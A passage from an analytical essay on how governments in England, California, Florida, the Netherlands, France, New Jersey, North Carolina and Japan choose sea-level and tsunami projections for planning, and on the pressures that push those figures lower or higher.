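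In *Half of US coastal communities underestimate sea level risks*, a 2023 press release from the American Geophysical Union, Garner argues that raising infrastructure after the sea has risen past the planned level is very costly. The release also notes that a park can flood occasionally without much harm, but a hospital can't. This is the critical quantile in words, with a different cost ratio for each site. Official rules in England, California, Florida, the Netherlands and France apply that idea to very different degrees.

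### England's percentiles

Under the Environment Agency's flood planning guidance for England, the percentile depends on where the water comes from, and sometimes on the type of building or how long it will last.

| Source of flooding | New house | Essential infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| River | 50th percentile | 70th |
| Heavy rain | 95th | 95th if it will last beyond 2100, otherwise 50th |
| Sea | Assess both 70th and 95th | Assess both, plus the H++ worst case for some major projects |

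The house falls under the 95th percentile for rain because planners must assume that housing lasts at least 100 years. If the percentiles were critical quantiles, the 50th for river floods would imply that underestimating the hazard costs as much as overestimating it, while the 95th for rain would imply that underestimating costs 19 times as much. But repairing a flooded living room costs about the same whether the water came from a river or a drain.

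The difference may have arisen because separate teams of scientists produced the river, rain and sea projections, and the Agency revised the three sets of allowances at different times. The cost of extra protection could also justify it, since a wider drain is cheap and a higher river allowance may rule out building on a site altogether, but this explanation seems less likely. The guidance doesn't include this argument, and building costs would have to differ greatly to justify a gap between 1 to 1 and 19 to 1.

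For the sea, the guidance requires developers to assess both percentiles instead of setting one. They must then consider how deep and fast the flooding would be, how vulnerable the building is, and whether the site has room for more defences later.

The Environment Agency's *Flood and coastal risk projects, schemes and strategies* tells authorities seeking government grants for sea defences to design them for the 70th percentile of RCP8.5, the high-emissions pathway. The authorities then test the design against the 95th percentile and, where flooding could be extreme, against H++. For London in 2099, the two percentiles are 0.86 and 1.13 metres of sea level rise. Authorities don't usually have to include H++ in the design or its economic case.

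The Environment Agency reasons that an authority can raise a defence later, once the sea reaches an agreed level, and so avoid over-engineering it now. Its *Managing flood risk in the face of a changing climate* (2021) gives the Thames Estuary 2100 plan as the leading example. In the newsvendor formula, the option to build later reduces the cost of aiming too low. If raising the defence in time cuts the cost ratio from 9 to 2.3, for example, the best choice drops from the 90th percentile to the 70th.

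This argument works only if someone will be there to do the topping up. The Agency accepts this, and recommends the approach where an operating authority stays responsible for monitoring the risk and acting on it. Where that isn't possible or economical, it suggests a precautionary approach, such as building once to an extreme allowance. A housing developer who sells the homes and leaves is closer to the second case. The English rules therefore respond to costs in a sensible way, but the Agency doesn't publish the cost estimates needed to judge whether the number should be 70 rather than 60 or 80.

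### California's risk aversion

The California Ocean Protection Council's 2024 guidance asks planners to work out how long a project must function, then test it against three of the state's five scenarios (Intermediate, Intermediate-High and High). The less flooding a project can tolerate, the higher the scenario planners should use. Surfrider, a group that campaigns to protect beaches, supports using the High scenario for long-lived projects that must not flood, such as nuclear plants within a few hundred feet of the shore.

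| Year | Intermediate | Intermediate-High | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 0.8 ft | 1.0 ft | 1.2 ft |
| 2100 | 3.1 ft | 4.9 ft | 6.6 ft |
| 2150 | 6.1 ft | 8.3 ft | 11.9 ft |

The most cautious choice is about 5 inches higher than the least cautious for a structure that has to last only until 2050, and 3.5 feet higher for one that has to last until 2100. Risk aversion therefore raises the requirements for long-lived projects much more than for short-lived ones.

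All three scenarios the Council recommends are cautious. It expects seas to rise between 1.6 and 3.1 feet by 2100, and the lowest of the three, the Intermediate scenario, is at the top of that range. This was a policy choice by the Council, which wrote the chapter on how to use the projections. The task force of scientists that wrote the chapters on future sea levels gave no policy direction. The Council describes its method as precautionary, with adaptation in phases to keep down the initial cost.

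The method ranks projects correctly, giving a power station a higher number than a footpath, but it doesn't establish how much higher the number should be, because the Council gives no probability for the High scenario. The state's previous guidance, from 2018, recommended an extreme scenario called H++, about 3 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, for the most risk-averse decisions. In January 2024 the California Ocean Protection Council (2024) announced that H++ was much higher than the best available science suggests, and the final version, adopted that June, leaves it out. The highest figure is now 2 metres, so a power station's most cautious allowance fell by a third although the damage from flooding it had not changed.

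Although a falling estimate of the danger is a good reason to lower an allowance, the allowance in this case followed the most extreme scenario that scientists would still support, much as it does under the rules for choosing without probabilities. England also uses the label H++, but its figure is 1.9 metres and dates from projections published in 2009. The Met Office reviewed that figure for the 2018 projections and kept it. The two worst cases differed by more than a metre until California dropped its own.

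### Florida's statute

Florida's legislature has already changed the scenario once. As filed, the Florida Senate's *SB 1954* (2021) required local assessments to use two scenarios at least as high as NOAA's 2017 intermediate-low and intermediate-high projections. The legislature's 2024 amendment replaces "intermediate-high" with the 2022 "intermediate" scenario. This confirms the drop from 1.5 to 1.0 metres of global rise by 2100 that Satellite Beach's draft assessment implied.

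Similar choices have caused open political fights in North Carolina and New Jersey, but Florida's House passed this bill by 119 votes to 0. The change was a small part of a large bill. The opening summary of the Florida House of Representatives' *Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2024) covers septic tanks, reclaimed water and a coral reef preserve, but doesn't mention the new scenario. The statute's statement of legislative intent doesn't explain it either.

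The lower scenario is defensible. California's Council describes Intermediate as a sensible upper bound for the most likely range by 2100, and considers Intermediate-High typical of a world where ice sheets melt quickly. Florida also looks only 20 and 50 years ahead. In California's figures, which come from the same federal scenarios, the two scenarios differ by 0.8 feet in 2070 and 1.8 feet in 2100. The statute sets a minimum, so a town may study a worse scenario.

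However, the same pair of scenarios applies to every critical asset, from hospitals and power stations to marinas and parks, so assessors don't have to treat a hospital more cautiously than a marina.

The upper scenario also sets the boundary of Florida's "area at risk". Since July 2024, a public body using state money has had to study the flood risk before it builds a critical asset there. A draft rule from the Florida Department of Environmental Protection (2023) tied the sea level in these studies to the highest scenario required for local assessments, replacing a reference to the 2017 intermediate-high scenario. So when legislators lowered the scenario for local assessments, they also shrank the area where public bodies must do these studies.

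Florida moved to a lower projection for this coverage threshold, which is hard to justify on cost. A builder whose site is wrongly included pays for one study, publishes it and can then go ahead, because the Florida Legislature created no penalty for ignoring the findings. A builder whose site is wrongly left out may put up a fire station that floods for decades. Since wrongly including a site costs so much less than wrongly leaving one out, under the formula the threshold should use a high projection.

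### The Dutch standards

Dutch law sets an allowable chance of flooding and leaves the height of the dikes to engineers. Since 2017, each stretch of the main defences has had its own standard, in most cases between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year. The standard for the stretch protecting the Borssele nuclear power station is 1 in a million. The Delta Commissioner, an official who coordinates national flood policy, proposed the new system in 2014, and parliament enacted it.

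The government calculated each standard in two main ways and generally kept the stricter result. One was a cost-benefit analysis of the kind that van Dantzig began and Eijgenraam developed, using the population and wealth expected in 2050. The other was a limit on individual risk, under which, by 2050, nobody living behind the main defences should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Some stretches got a stricter standard because a flood there could kill many people at once or destroy vital infrastructure.

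Suppose that a flood kills a share m of the people present and that a share e of residents leave in time. The yearly chance of a flood, P, must then satisfy

P × m × (1 − e) ≤ 1/100,000

If m is 1% and e is 50%, both invented values, P can be at most 1 in 500. Van Dantzig's cost figures for Central Holland gave an optimal flood chance of about 1 in 31,000, which is stricter, so the cost-benefit result sets the standard there. In a rural area with a hundredth as much to lose and the same building costs, the cost-benefit optimum would be 1 in 310, so the limit on individual risk would set the standard instead. The Dutch therefore set a minimum for everyone on a principle of equal treatment, and use costs to decide how much extra protection rich areas get.

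Costs don't determine the exact numbers either, because the government rounded most of the results into six classes, each about three times as strict as the one before. On van Dantzig's figures, cutting the chance of a flood to a third requires raising a dike by about 40 centimetres, so rounding to the nearest class changes the height by at most about 20 centimetres. That is much less than the difference between two sea-level scenarios for 2100.

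As van Dantzig's formula implies, the choice of sea-level scenario affects the height of a Dutch dike much more than it affects the legal standard. If scientists raise their projections, engineers must build higher to meet the same standard, but parliament doesn't have to vote again. The choice of forecast and quantile still matters, but it is made at the design stage, where fewer people are watching. Economic growth, by contrast, will eventually require parliament to tighten the standards, for the reason Eijgenraam gave.

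### France's reference trajectory

France has chosen a single warming path for all its adaptation planning. The *trajectoire de réchauffement de référence*, or TRACC, assumes that mainland France will warm by 2 °C by 2030, 2.7 °C by 2050 and 4 °C by 2100, relative to pre-industrial levels. According to the Haut Conseil pour le climat (2025), the government's independent climate advisers, these levels correspond to global warming of 1.5, 2 and 3 °C, because mainland France warms faster than the global average.

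The *Point d'avancement du PNACC* (2026), a progress report from the Ministère de la Transition écologique, the environment ministry, describes the 4 °C trajectory as the warming France should expect. On that description it is a central estimate rather than a high-end scenario, and someone building a nuclear plant would want to test against greater warming. A 2025 finance report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, calls the trajectory more pessimistic than the path envisaged in the Paris Agreement, but that path is a target rather than a forecast.

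The main reason for the trajectory is coordination. Members of parliament who proposed a bill in the Assemblée nationale to put a common reference into law wanted the state to consider adaptation whenever it spends money. If a railway is designed for 2 °C of warming and the drains beside it for 4 °C, some of the money spent on the drains may be wasted, because the railway will fail first. A common trajectory also makes it harder for an agency to pick whichever forecast suits its budget.

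The French government put the warming trajectory into the environment code by decree in January 2026. The decree covers how to prepare and update the trajectory, and a separate ministerial order sets the temperatures, so a minister can change them without rewriting the decree. Agra's *Le rythme du réchauffement à 4°C en 2100 inscrit dans la règlementation* (2026) reports that the temperatures draw on work by the IPCC, French researchers and the national weather service.

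It is less clear what anyone must do with them. During the consultation on the draft decree, 21 responses expressed regret that opponents of a project would not be able to invoke the trajectory against it in court, and three expressed approval, according to the summary by the Ministère de la Transition écologique. After publication, the member of parliament Denis Fégné still had to ask the minister about the trajectory's legal force and practical use, in *Portée juridique et utilité opérationnelle de la TRACC*. A temperature also doesn't determine a floor height or a pipe width. Sea level responds to warming over centuries, and scientists disagree about how much ice a given temperature will melt, so anyone designing a sea wall for 4 °C of warming still has to choose a quantile of projected sea-level rise.

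### Which choices follow from costs?

| Place | Scenario or standard | Planning horizon | Who chose it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 50th, 70th or 95th percentile, with H++ as a test | Up to 2125 | Environment Agency, in guidance | Resilience without over-engineering |
| California | Intermediate, Intermediate-High and High | Life of the project, with figures to 2150 | Ocean Protection Council, in guidance | Precaution, especially where flooding is intolerable |
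| Florida | Intermediate-low and intermediate, or the state's own projections | 20 and 50 years | Legislature, in statute | None in the statute |
| Netherlands | Flood chance, mostly 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year | 2050 | Parliament, on the Delta Commissioner's proposal | Costs and benefits, and a minimum of safety for everyone |
| France | Warming of 2, 2.7 and 4 °C | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Government, by decree and ministerial order | A common reference for all planning |

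A threshold based on a critical quantile should change when the losses from failure change, as the Dutch standards do. They vary more than 300-fold between stretches of dike, largely because potential flood losses vary, and the government explicitly worked out how the two are related. The limit on individual risk is a deliberate exception.

England and California partly adjust their choice of projection to the stakes. English river allowances rise from the 50th percentile to the 70th for essential infrastructure, and the design rule for sea defences considers whether an authority can add height later. But experts chose the round numbers 50, 70 and 95 by judgement, and the Agency applies them to very different costs. California adjusts more freely, but without probabilities nobody can check whether it adjusts enough.

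Florida's pair of scenarios and the French trajectory are conventions that stay the same whether the project is a hospital or a car park. They are easy to apply and let a government compare or coordinate thousands of local plans, which both governments say they want to do. They work less well as the only test for a building that must not flood, but neither government has to use them that way.

For ordinary buildings, the different methods lead to similar allowances for sea level rise. England's 70th percentile for London is 0.86 metres around 2100, California's Intermediate scenario is 0.94, Florida's upper scenario corresponds to a global rise of 1.0, and the median single figure in the survey was 0.90, though the baselines and local land movements differ slightly. The allowances differ more for buildings whose failure would do the most harm. A cautious English designer who uses the 95th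 percentile would allow 1.13 metres in London, while a Californian designer who uses the High scenario would allow 2.0.

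## What pushes regulators towards lower projections?

Official forecasts in New Jersey, North Carolina and Japan implied a need for expensive protection, and the authorities then lowered the figures or delayed acting on them. Opponents of the high figures criticized the science as well as the cost, and in New Jersey they were partly right about the science.

### New Jersey's REAL rule

In August 2024 New Jersey's Department of Environmental Protection proposed the Resilient Environments and Landscapes (REAL) rule. It would have required new and substantially improved buildings in tidal flood zones to stand 5 feet above the federal base flood level, the height that floods have a 1% chance of reaching in any year. The 5 feet came from a 2019 report by a panel of scientists that Rutgers University convened. According to the department, the panel estimated a 17% chance that the sea would rise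 more than 5.1 feet by 2100 if the world warmed by 3.5 °C.

Builders, business groups and coastal mayors objected. *Just What the Regulated Community Didn't Need* (LexBlog, 2025), a law firm's commentary, called the 5 feet "vastly conservative" because it has only a 17% chance of being exceeded, and predicted that opponents would challenge the rule on this ground. But a 17% chance of exceedance is the 83rd percentile, which is the right choice if underestimating the rise by a foot costs about five times as much as overestimating it by a foot. That ratio isn't extreme for a house that may still be standing in 2100.

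In July 2025 the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection cut the height to 4 feet. Its press release, *DEP Announces Proposed Changes to Coastal Flooding Regulations* (2025), attributes the cut to both revised projections and feedback from coastal leaders and other stakeholders. Rivard's *Murphy administration makes major changes to NJ sea-level rise rule* (2025) calls the cut a concession to mayors and developers, and quotes the environment commissioner, Shawn LaTourette, as saying that coastal communities "are comfortable with a higher level of risk."

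The department's own figures make it possible to separate the two explanations.

| | 2024 proposal | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed warming by 2100 | 3.5 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Median sea-level rise | 3.3 ft | 3.1 ft |
| 83rd percentile | 5.1 ft | 4.4 ft |
| Height in the rule | 5 ft | 4 ft |
| Rough chance that the sea rises further | 18% | 25% |

(The last row assumes that the upper half of each forecast follows a normal curve.) The department used the 83rd percentile both times, so the lower warming assumption accounts for 0.7 feet of the cut. The remaining 0.3 feet arose because the department rounded 5.1 feet down to 5 and 4.4 feet down to 4. LaTourette's remark about risk applies only to the rounding, because keeping the same percentile leaves the accepted risk unchanged. The implied cost ratio fell from a little over 4 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

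The timing is harder to explain by science. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Notice of Substantial Change* (2025) refers to a scientific consensus on 2.7 °C that grew after the August 2024 proposal. But it cites a Rutgers comparison from 2023, and the Climate Action Tracker, a research project that estimates warming under current policies, had been publishing figures of about 2.7 °C since 2021. The department could therefore have proposed the lower figure at the start. It may have settled its science early in a long drafting process, as agencies often do, but it reopened the question only after receiving thousands of comments.

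Later evidence supports the lower figure of 4 feet. The New Jersey Climate Change Resource Center's *New Jersey's Rising Seas and Changing Coastal Storms* (2025) summarises the results that a new Rutgers panel reported in November 2025. On the intermediate emissions path, which the panel considers most consistent with current policy, the sea is likely to rise by 2.2 to 3.8 feet by 2100, or by up to 4.5 feet if ice sheets break up rapidly. The panel left the choice of projection to decision makers, who could defend 4 feet on this evidence but would have needed a new argument for 5 feet.

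*Resilient Environments And Landscapes Rule Updates* (Gullace, 2026) lists other changes made in July 2025, which had nothing to do with warming. The department dropped a 3% limit on paved and built-over ground in places that the sea is expected to cover by 2100, and it gave developers 180 days after adoption to submit applications under the old rules. These changes look like concessions, regardless of one's view of the 4-foot figure.

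The department adopted the rule on 20 January 2026, Governor Phil Murphy's last day in office. The builders' association and the state's main business lobby appealed, and four coastal counties sued, arguing that the department exceeded its powers. According to ENR's *NJ Punts on Enacting Tougher Coastal Development Rules*, the builders want the elevation requirement halved. The new governor, Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat like Murphy, announced in May that developers would have another year, until 20 July 2027, to apply under the old rules. Burd, writing for a property news site, reports that the official reason for the extension was to allow time to consult and to find "targeted improvements".

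The legal position was still unclear in the autumn. The National Law Review's *New Jersey REAL Development Rules in Flux as State Weighs Changes* explains that the department issued guidance in the summer for applications that arrived before the extension became law. On 21 September, environmental groups announced in Insider NJ's *Environmental advocates disappointed by flood rule rollbacks* (2026) that the state had reinstated the old regulations that day. *Environmental advocates criticize Sherrill administration over REAL flood rules* (Seewald, 2026), published the same afternoon, still described the extension as a proposal.

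Nobody has lowered the 4-foot figure. But the old standards rely on flood records that end in 2000 and include no future sea-level rise, so any building approved under them effectively has a projection of zero. The delay therefore reduces such a building's protection far more than the cut from 5 feet to 4 did.

### North Carolina's House Bill 819

North Carolina's legislature intervened before the state had a rule on sea-level rise. In March 2010, scientists advising the Coastal Resources Commission, which regulates coastal development, estimated that the sea would rise by 15 to 55 inches by 2100. They recommended planning for 39 inches, or 1 metre. The sea would rise 15 inches if it kept rising at its existing rate, and would rise further only if the rate increased.

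The recommendation was not especially cautious. It lies three fifths of the way up the panel's range, which under minimax regret implies that a foot too little is only one and a half times as bad as a foot too much. The upper scenario that Florida now requires also has a global rise of one metre.

NC-20, a group of coastal officials and business people in North Carolina, argued that tide gauges showed no acceleration in sea-level rise and that maps based on a 39-inch rise would depress property values and block development. In 2012, a state Senate draft of House Bill 819 adopted the group's approach. It allowed official rates of sea-level rise to be based only on straight-line extrapolation of data since 1900, and excluded scenarios of acceleration. The draft drew national ridicule, including from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

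The final law was milder than its reputation. It took effect in August 2012 without Governor Beverly Perdue's signature and barred state agencies from defining a rate of sea-level change for regulatory purposes until July 2016. Supporters presented the pause as time to get the science right. The law ordered the panel to produce a new assessment by March 2015 covering the full range of views, including the hypothesis that sea level might fall. It also required the Commission to weigh the costs and benefits of regulating, which is reasonable, and let counties and towns set their own rates.

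The Commission then told the panel to look only 30 years ahead. For 2015 to 2045, the panel's 2015 report gave these central estimates at two tide gauges:

| Assumption | Duck (north) | Wilmington (south) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rate continues | 5.4 in | 2.4 in |
| Low emissions | 7.1 in | 5.8 in |
| High emissions | 8.1 in | 6.8 in |

The official science again included acceleration, which made a difference even over 30 years. At Wilmington, the linear projection that the Senate draft would have required is about a third of the high-emissions figure.

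The 2015 report's projections were lower than the 2010 report's because they ran only to 2045 instead of 2100. Suppose the sea had started in 2010 at the rate that gives 15 inches by 2100, then accelerated steadily enough to reach 39 inches instead. It would rise about 8.6 inches between 2015 and 2045, which is close to the panel's high-emissions figure for Duck. The 2015 report therefore didn't refute the 2010 one, though comparing 39 inches with 8 could easily give that impression.

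The 8-inch figure was better than the 39-inch one for decisions that last 30 years, but it was a poor basis for approving a bridge or a new subdivision, which will usually outlast 2045. The *North Carolina Climate Science Report*, by Kunkel and colleagues (2020), written after a change of governor, again gave projections to 2100. In *Acceleration of U.S. Southeast and Gulf coast sea-level rise amplified by internal climate variability*, Dangendorf and colleagues (2023) found that the sea south of Cape Hatteras had risen by more than 10 millimetres a year since 2010. That is equivalent to about 12 inches in 30 years, compared with the earlier figure of 8. They attribute part of the rise to natural swings in the ocean, so the rate may not last.

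### The tsunami forecast for Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant opened in 1971 with a design tsunami height of 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that relied mainly on historical earthquakes. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

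In July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion forecast that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a type that causes unusually large tsunamis, could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where no such earthquake had been recorded. It estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. The Headquarters later graded its confidence in these probabilities C, on a scale from A to D.

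The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, asked TEPCO that August to calculate what such an earthquake would do to the plant. TEPCO's staff objected, and the agency did not pursue the request. In 2006 the agency ordered all operators to recheck their plants against new seismic guidelines, and TEPCO's engineers concluded that they would have to account for the 2002 forecast. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary modelled the destructive 1896 tsunami as if it had started farther south along the trench, off Fukushima, and calculated a flood height of up to 15.7 metres.

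Engineers presented the result in June to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. They estimated that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. In July Muto decided that TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast and would keep using the existing method in the meantime. In 2009 that method produced an estimate of 6.1 metres, and TEPCO raised some pump motors to match. The same year a geologist on the agency's review panel warned about the great tsunami of 869, for which TEPCO had calculated heights of about 9 metres. The agency learned of those figures but ordered no new defences. TEPCO gave the agency the 15.7-metre result on 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site to about 15 metres, and three reactors melted down.

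The independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was man-made. It found that the regulator had become captive to the companies it regulated, partly because they knew more than it did. TEPCO's own reform task force admitted the same year that managers had feared that new safety measures would alarm local people, strengthen lawsuits and lead to demands to shut plants down.

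Courts have mostly been more lenient towards the executives and the state. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to evacuees. It reasoned that a wall designed for the forecast tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was much larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented. A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder suit. It considered the 2002 forecast credible and thought that watertight doors would probably have prevented the disaster. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another executive on criminal charges. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the shareholder judgment, finding that the forecast had not given the executives enough reason to expect such a tsunami.

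These rulings concern personal guilt and state liability. A forecast too uncertain to convict an executive can still justify building a wall. Suppose the wall cost 50 billion yen and would have stopped the forecast tsunami, and the plant had 20 years left to run. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 4% in 20, so the wall would be worth building if it prevented a loss of more than about 1.25 trillion yen. For a manager who gave the forecast only a one in ten chance of being right, that threshold would be about 12.5 trillion yen. In 2016, the government estimated the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen. Nobody at TEPCO had that estimate in 2008, but the calculation shows why doubts about the forecast did not justify ignoring it.

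Cheaper measures were also available while the experts deliberated. At the Tokai Daini plant, about 110 kilometres to the south, the operator had responded to a prefectural tsunami estimate by raising the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Workers had not finished sealing the wall and one pump flooded, but the others kept running and the operator cooled the reactor safely.

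### Costs now and benefits later

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the standard explanation for this kind of resistance in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a rule puts its costs on a few organised groups and spreads its benefits across many people, the few have more reason to fight the rule than the many have to defend it. The benefits of protection against future hazards also come later than the costs. Developers pay this year, but many of the people who would escape a flood in 2080 have not been born.

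The best statistical evidence about the delay comes from a study of voters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the incumbent party for relief payments but not for spending on preparedness, even though the paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. An elected official who insists on a high projection can therefore expect opposition and little credit.

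New Jersey fits this account fairly well. The head of a commercial property association counted more than 130 mayors against the REAL rule, and leaders of the governor's own party in the legislature opposed it. Opponents mostly argued from the price of housing. Officials in Norfolk, Virginia, have used the same argument. WVTF's *Norfolk considering rolling back building standards meant to boost climate resilience* (2026) reports that the city may make some of its flood-resilience requirements optional for large developments because it considers them a barrier to housing. (The city also doubts that they work.)

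However, environmental groups were organised too, and hold three seats on the closed group advising New Jersey on amendments, compared with five for trade associations. Some of the cost complaints seem exaggerated. The Bloustein School's *New Jersey finalizes higher elevation standards for the shore* (2026) reports that the mayor of Cape May worries about renovating the town's Victorian houses but expects the extra height to add little to the cost of a new home.

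Mayors who accept more risk may also be giving the regulator useful information. The critical quantile depends on how much people mind flooding compared with paying for extra height, and residents know this better than scientists do. Their preferences are a weaker guide when someone else will pay for the damage. Federal flood insurance and disaster aid spread American flood losses across the country, so a town that chooses a low projection keeps the savings and passes part of the risk to others.

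### Forecasts from the regulated firm

A regulator that relies on a company for its forecasts can end up with a low figure without public argument. The evidence for this from Fukushima is unusually good because investigators and courts obtained TEPCO's internal documents and questioned its staff. The company ran the tsunami model and decided when to report the result. It also referred the dispute to a committee of the engineering society, where about half the members came from the power industry. The government's forecast was public, so the regulator could have commissioned its own calculation in 2002, but it lacked the staff and had little inclination to do so.

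In the two American states, publicly appointed scientists made the forecasts and published them, so opponents had to fight them in hearings, legislatures and courts. The opponents still got much of what they wanted, but everyone could see which number had changed and who had asked for the change.

### Strategic misrepresentation

Some forecasts are low because the forecaster wants a particular decision. Martin Wachs, a planning scholar, interviewed people who had worked on forecasts for American public transport projects. In *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (1990), he reported that many had repeatedly revised their figures on their superiors' instructions until the figures supported the project. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues later called this strategic misrepresentation, meaning deliberate distortion to get a project approved. Their *Underestimating Costs in Public Works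 Projects: Error or Lie?* (2002) examined 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten had cost more than estimated, the average overrun across all the projects was 28%, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates and shrink with experience, so Flyvbjerg's team concluded that forecasters were lying.

This striking pattern doesn't establish intent. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls – Deception or selection?*, showed that honest forecasts can produce the same pattern. If governments build the projects that look cheapest, they will disproportionately pick those whose costs forecasters happened to underestimate. Wachs's interviews are better evidence of lying, though we can't tell from them how common it is.

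The theory also applies to hazards, because a developer or plant operator gains from a low forecast of danger just as a railway's promoter gains from a low forecast of cost. But none of the three cases shows anyone falsifying a hazard forecast. TEPCO's engineers calculated 15.7 metres and reported it accurately to their managers, who asked for another opinion and kept using the old figure. In North Carolina, opponents of the forecast attacked it openly. A party that dislikes a forecast rarely seems to need to fake a new one, because it can usually find a more convenient method or horizon, or ask for more study.

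### Scientists' caution

Pressure towards low figures can also come from scientists. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argue that scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism make researchers more afraid of raising a false alarm than of understating a danger. Part of their evidence is that sea level rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's central projection was below 2. They also cite the IPCC's 2007 report, whose headline range for sea-level rise, 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, left out rapid changes in ice flow because scientists couldn't yet model them well. A planner who used that range without reading the notes would have assumed that these changes would add nothing to sea level.

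Other comparisons show much less bias. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) checked the IPCC's mid-1990s sea-level projection. It had predicted a rise of about 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the observed rise was 9, but it had badly underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets. The bias towards caution seems real for ice, but small or absent for better understood processes.

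Scientists' projections have also erred on the high side. The federal "Extreme" sea-level scenario and California's H++ both relied on a theory of fast Antarctic collapse that later research weakened, so regulators who dropped them were following the evidence. The evidence also supported 0.7 feet of New Jersey's one-foot reduction. Many official figures from the 2010s relied on the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, which most researchers now consider unlikely.

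New Jersey's 2019 scientific panel included rapid ice loss, which scientists don't understand well, in every sea-level projection. The 2025 panel published one set of projections with it and another without. The newer format gives a more accurate picture of what scientists know, but it also gives a regulator under pressure an official figure that is 0.7 feet lower. Choosing that figure amounts to assuming that the ice will not break up quickly.

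## What pushes regulators towards higher projections?

Regulators choose high projections partly because they fear underestimating a danger, but a lot also depends on which figures already exist when they need one. Climate modellers created RCP8.5, the high-emissions pathway behind many official sea-level figures, for use in research, and coastal agencies later designed sea walls around it. British emergency planners get their high figures from a different tradition, the "reasonable worst case".

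### How RCP8.5 became a planning default

RCP8.5 assumes fast population growth, slow income growth and only modest gains in energy efficiency, which lead to high energy demand and high emissions. Its creators chose it in 2007 to represent the 10% of existing scenarios that produced the most heating. This doesn't give it a 10% chance of coming true. As *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains, nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so the percentage only reflects what modellers had chosen to study. A successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same heating by 2100 with slow population growth and fast income growth.

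Modellers had a practical reason to run an extreme pathway. The climate varies from decade to decade even without human influence, so every simulation mixes the effect of greenhouse gases (the signal) with random variation. Averaging n runs shrinks the random part by a factor of √n. If a milder pathway gives half the signal, modellers need four times as many runs to see it equally clearly, and each run uses a lot of computer time. According to *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022), research groups have run many of their large sets of repeated simulations only for the highest pathway, which usually gives a larger signal. This choice makes sense for studying how heatwaves respond to warming, but it does not reflect how likely the pathway is.

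Planners who need local figures have to use existing climate simulations, which arrive late. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of about five years in the previous round, from 2015 to 2020, between producing the emissions scenarios and finishing the simulations. Studies of local impacts came later still. A rule from the early 2020s could therefore depend on expectations about coal from 2015 or earlier.

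England's grant guidance for sea defences names RCP8.5, and its planning allowances for new housing use the same pathway without naming it. Both apply a cautious percentile to a cautious pathway, a mild form of the compounding that critics found in cancer regulation. Suppose RCP8.5 has a 10% chance of occurring, and that on all other pathways the sea has only a 1% chance of exceeding RCP8.5's 95th percentile, the "upper end" allowance. The overall chance of exceeding that allowance is then 1.4% instead of 5%, and the implied cost ratio is about 70 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

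### The argument over "business as usual"

Many researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were where the world was heading without new climate policies. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked them to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) cites an earlier objection to the pathway, a 2017 paper by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, who thought SSP5-8.5 very unlikely because it needs coal use to expand massively in place of other energy sources. It also quotes the IPCC's 2021 report, which called the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios low but still gave SSP5-8.5 a prominent place.

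Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the RCP8.5 emissions pathway as a tool for measuring physical risk, especially over the next few decades. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, and they found that RCP8.5 matched the historical total to within 1%. They also judged it the best match through mid-century under current and stated policies.

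The historical match is weak evidence, because the pathways start from the same emissions and had little time to diverge. When researchers applied the same test to the newer generation of scenarios, two middle pathways fitted near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5 did. The mid-century claim matters more to a regulator, but it helps least with rules that look ahead to 2100, where the choice of pathway makes the largest difference. In North Carolina's 2015 figures, high emissions added only an inch to the low-emissions estimate of sea-level rise at Duck over 30 years. For 2100, Schwalm's team claimed only that RCP8.5's level of emissions was still highly plausible.

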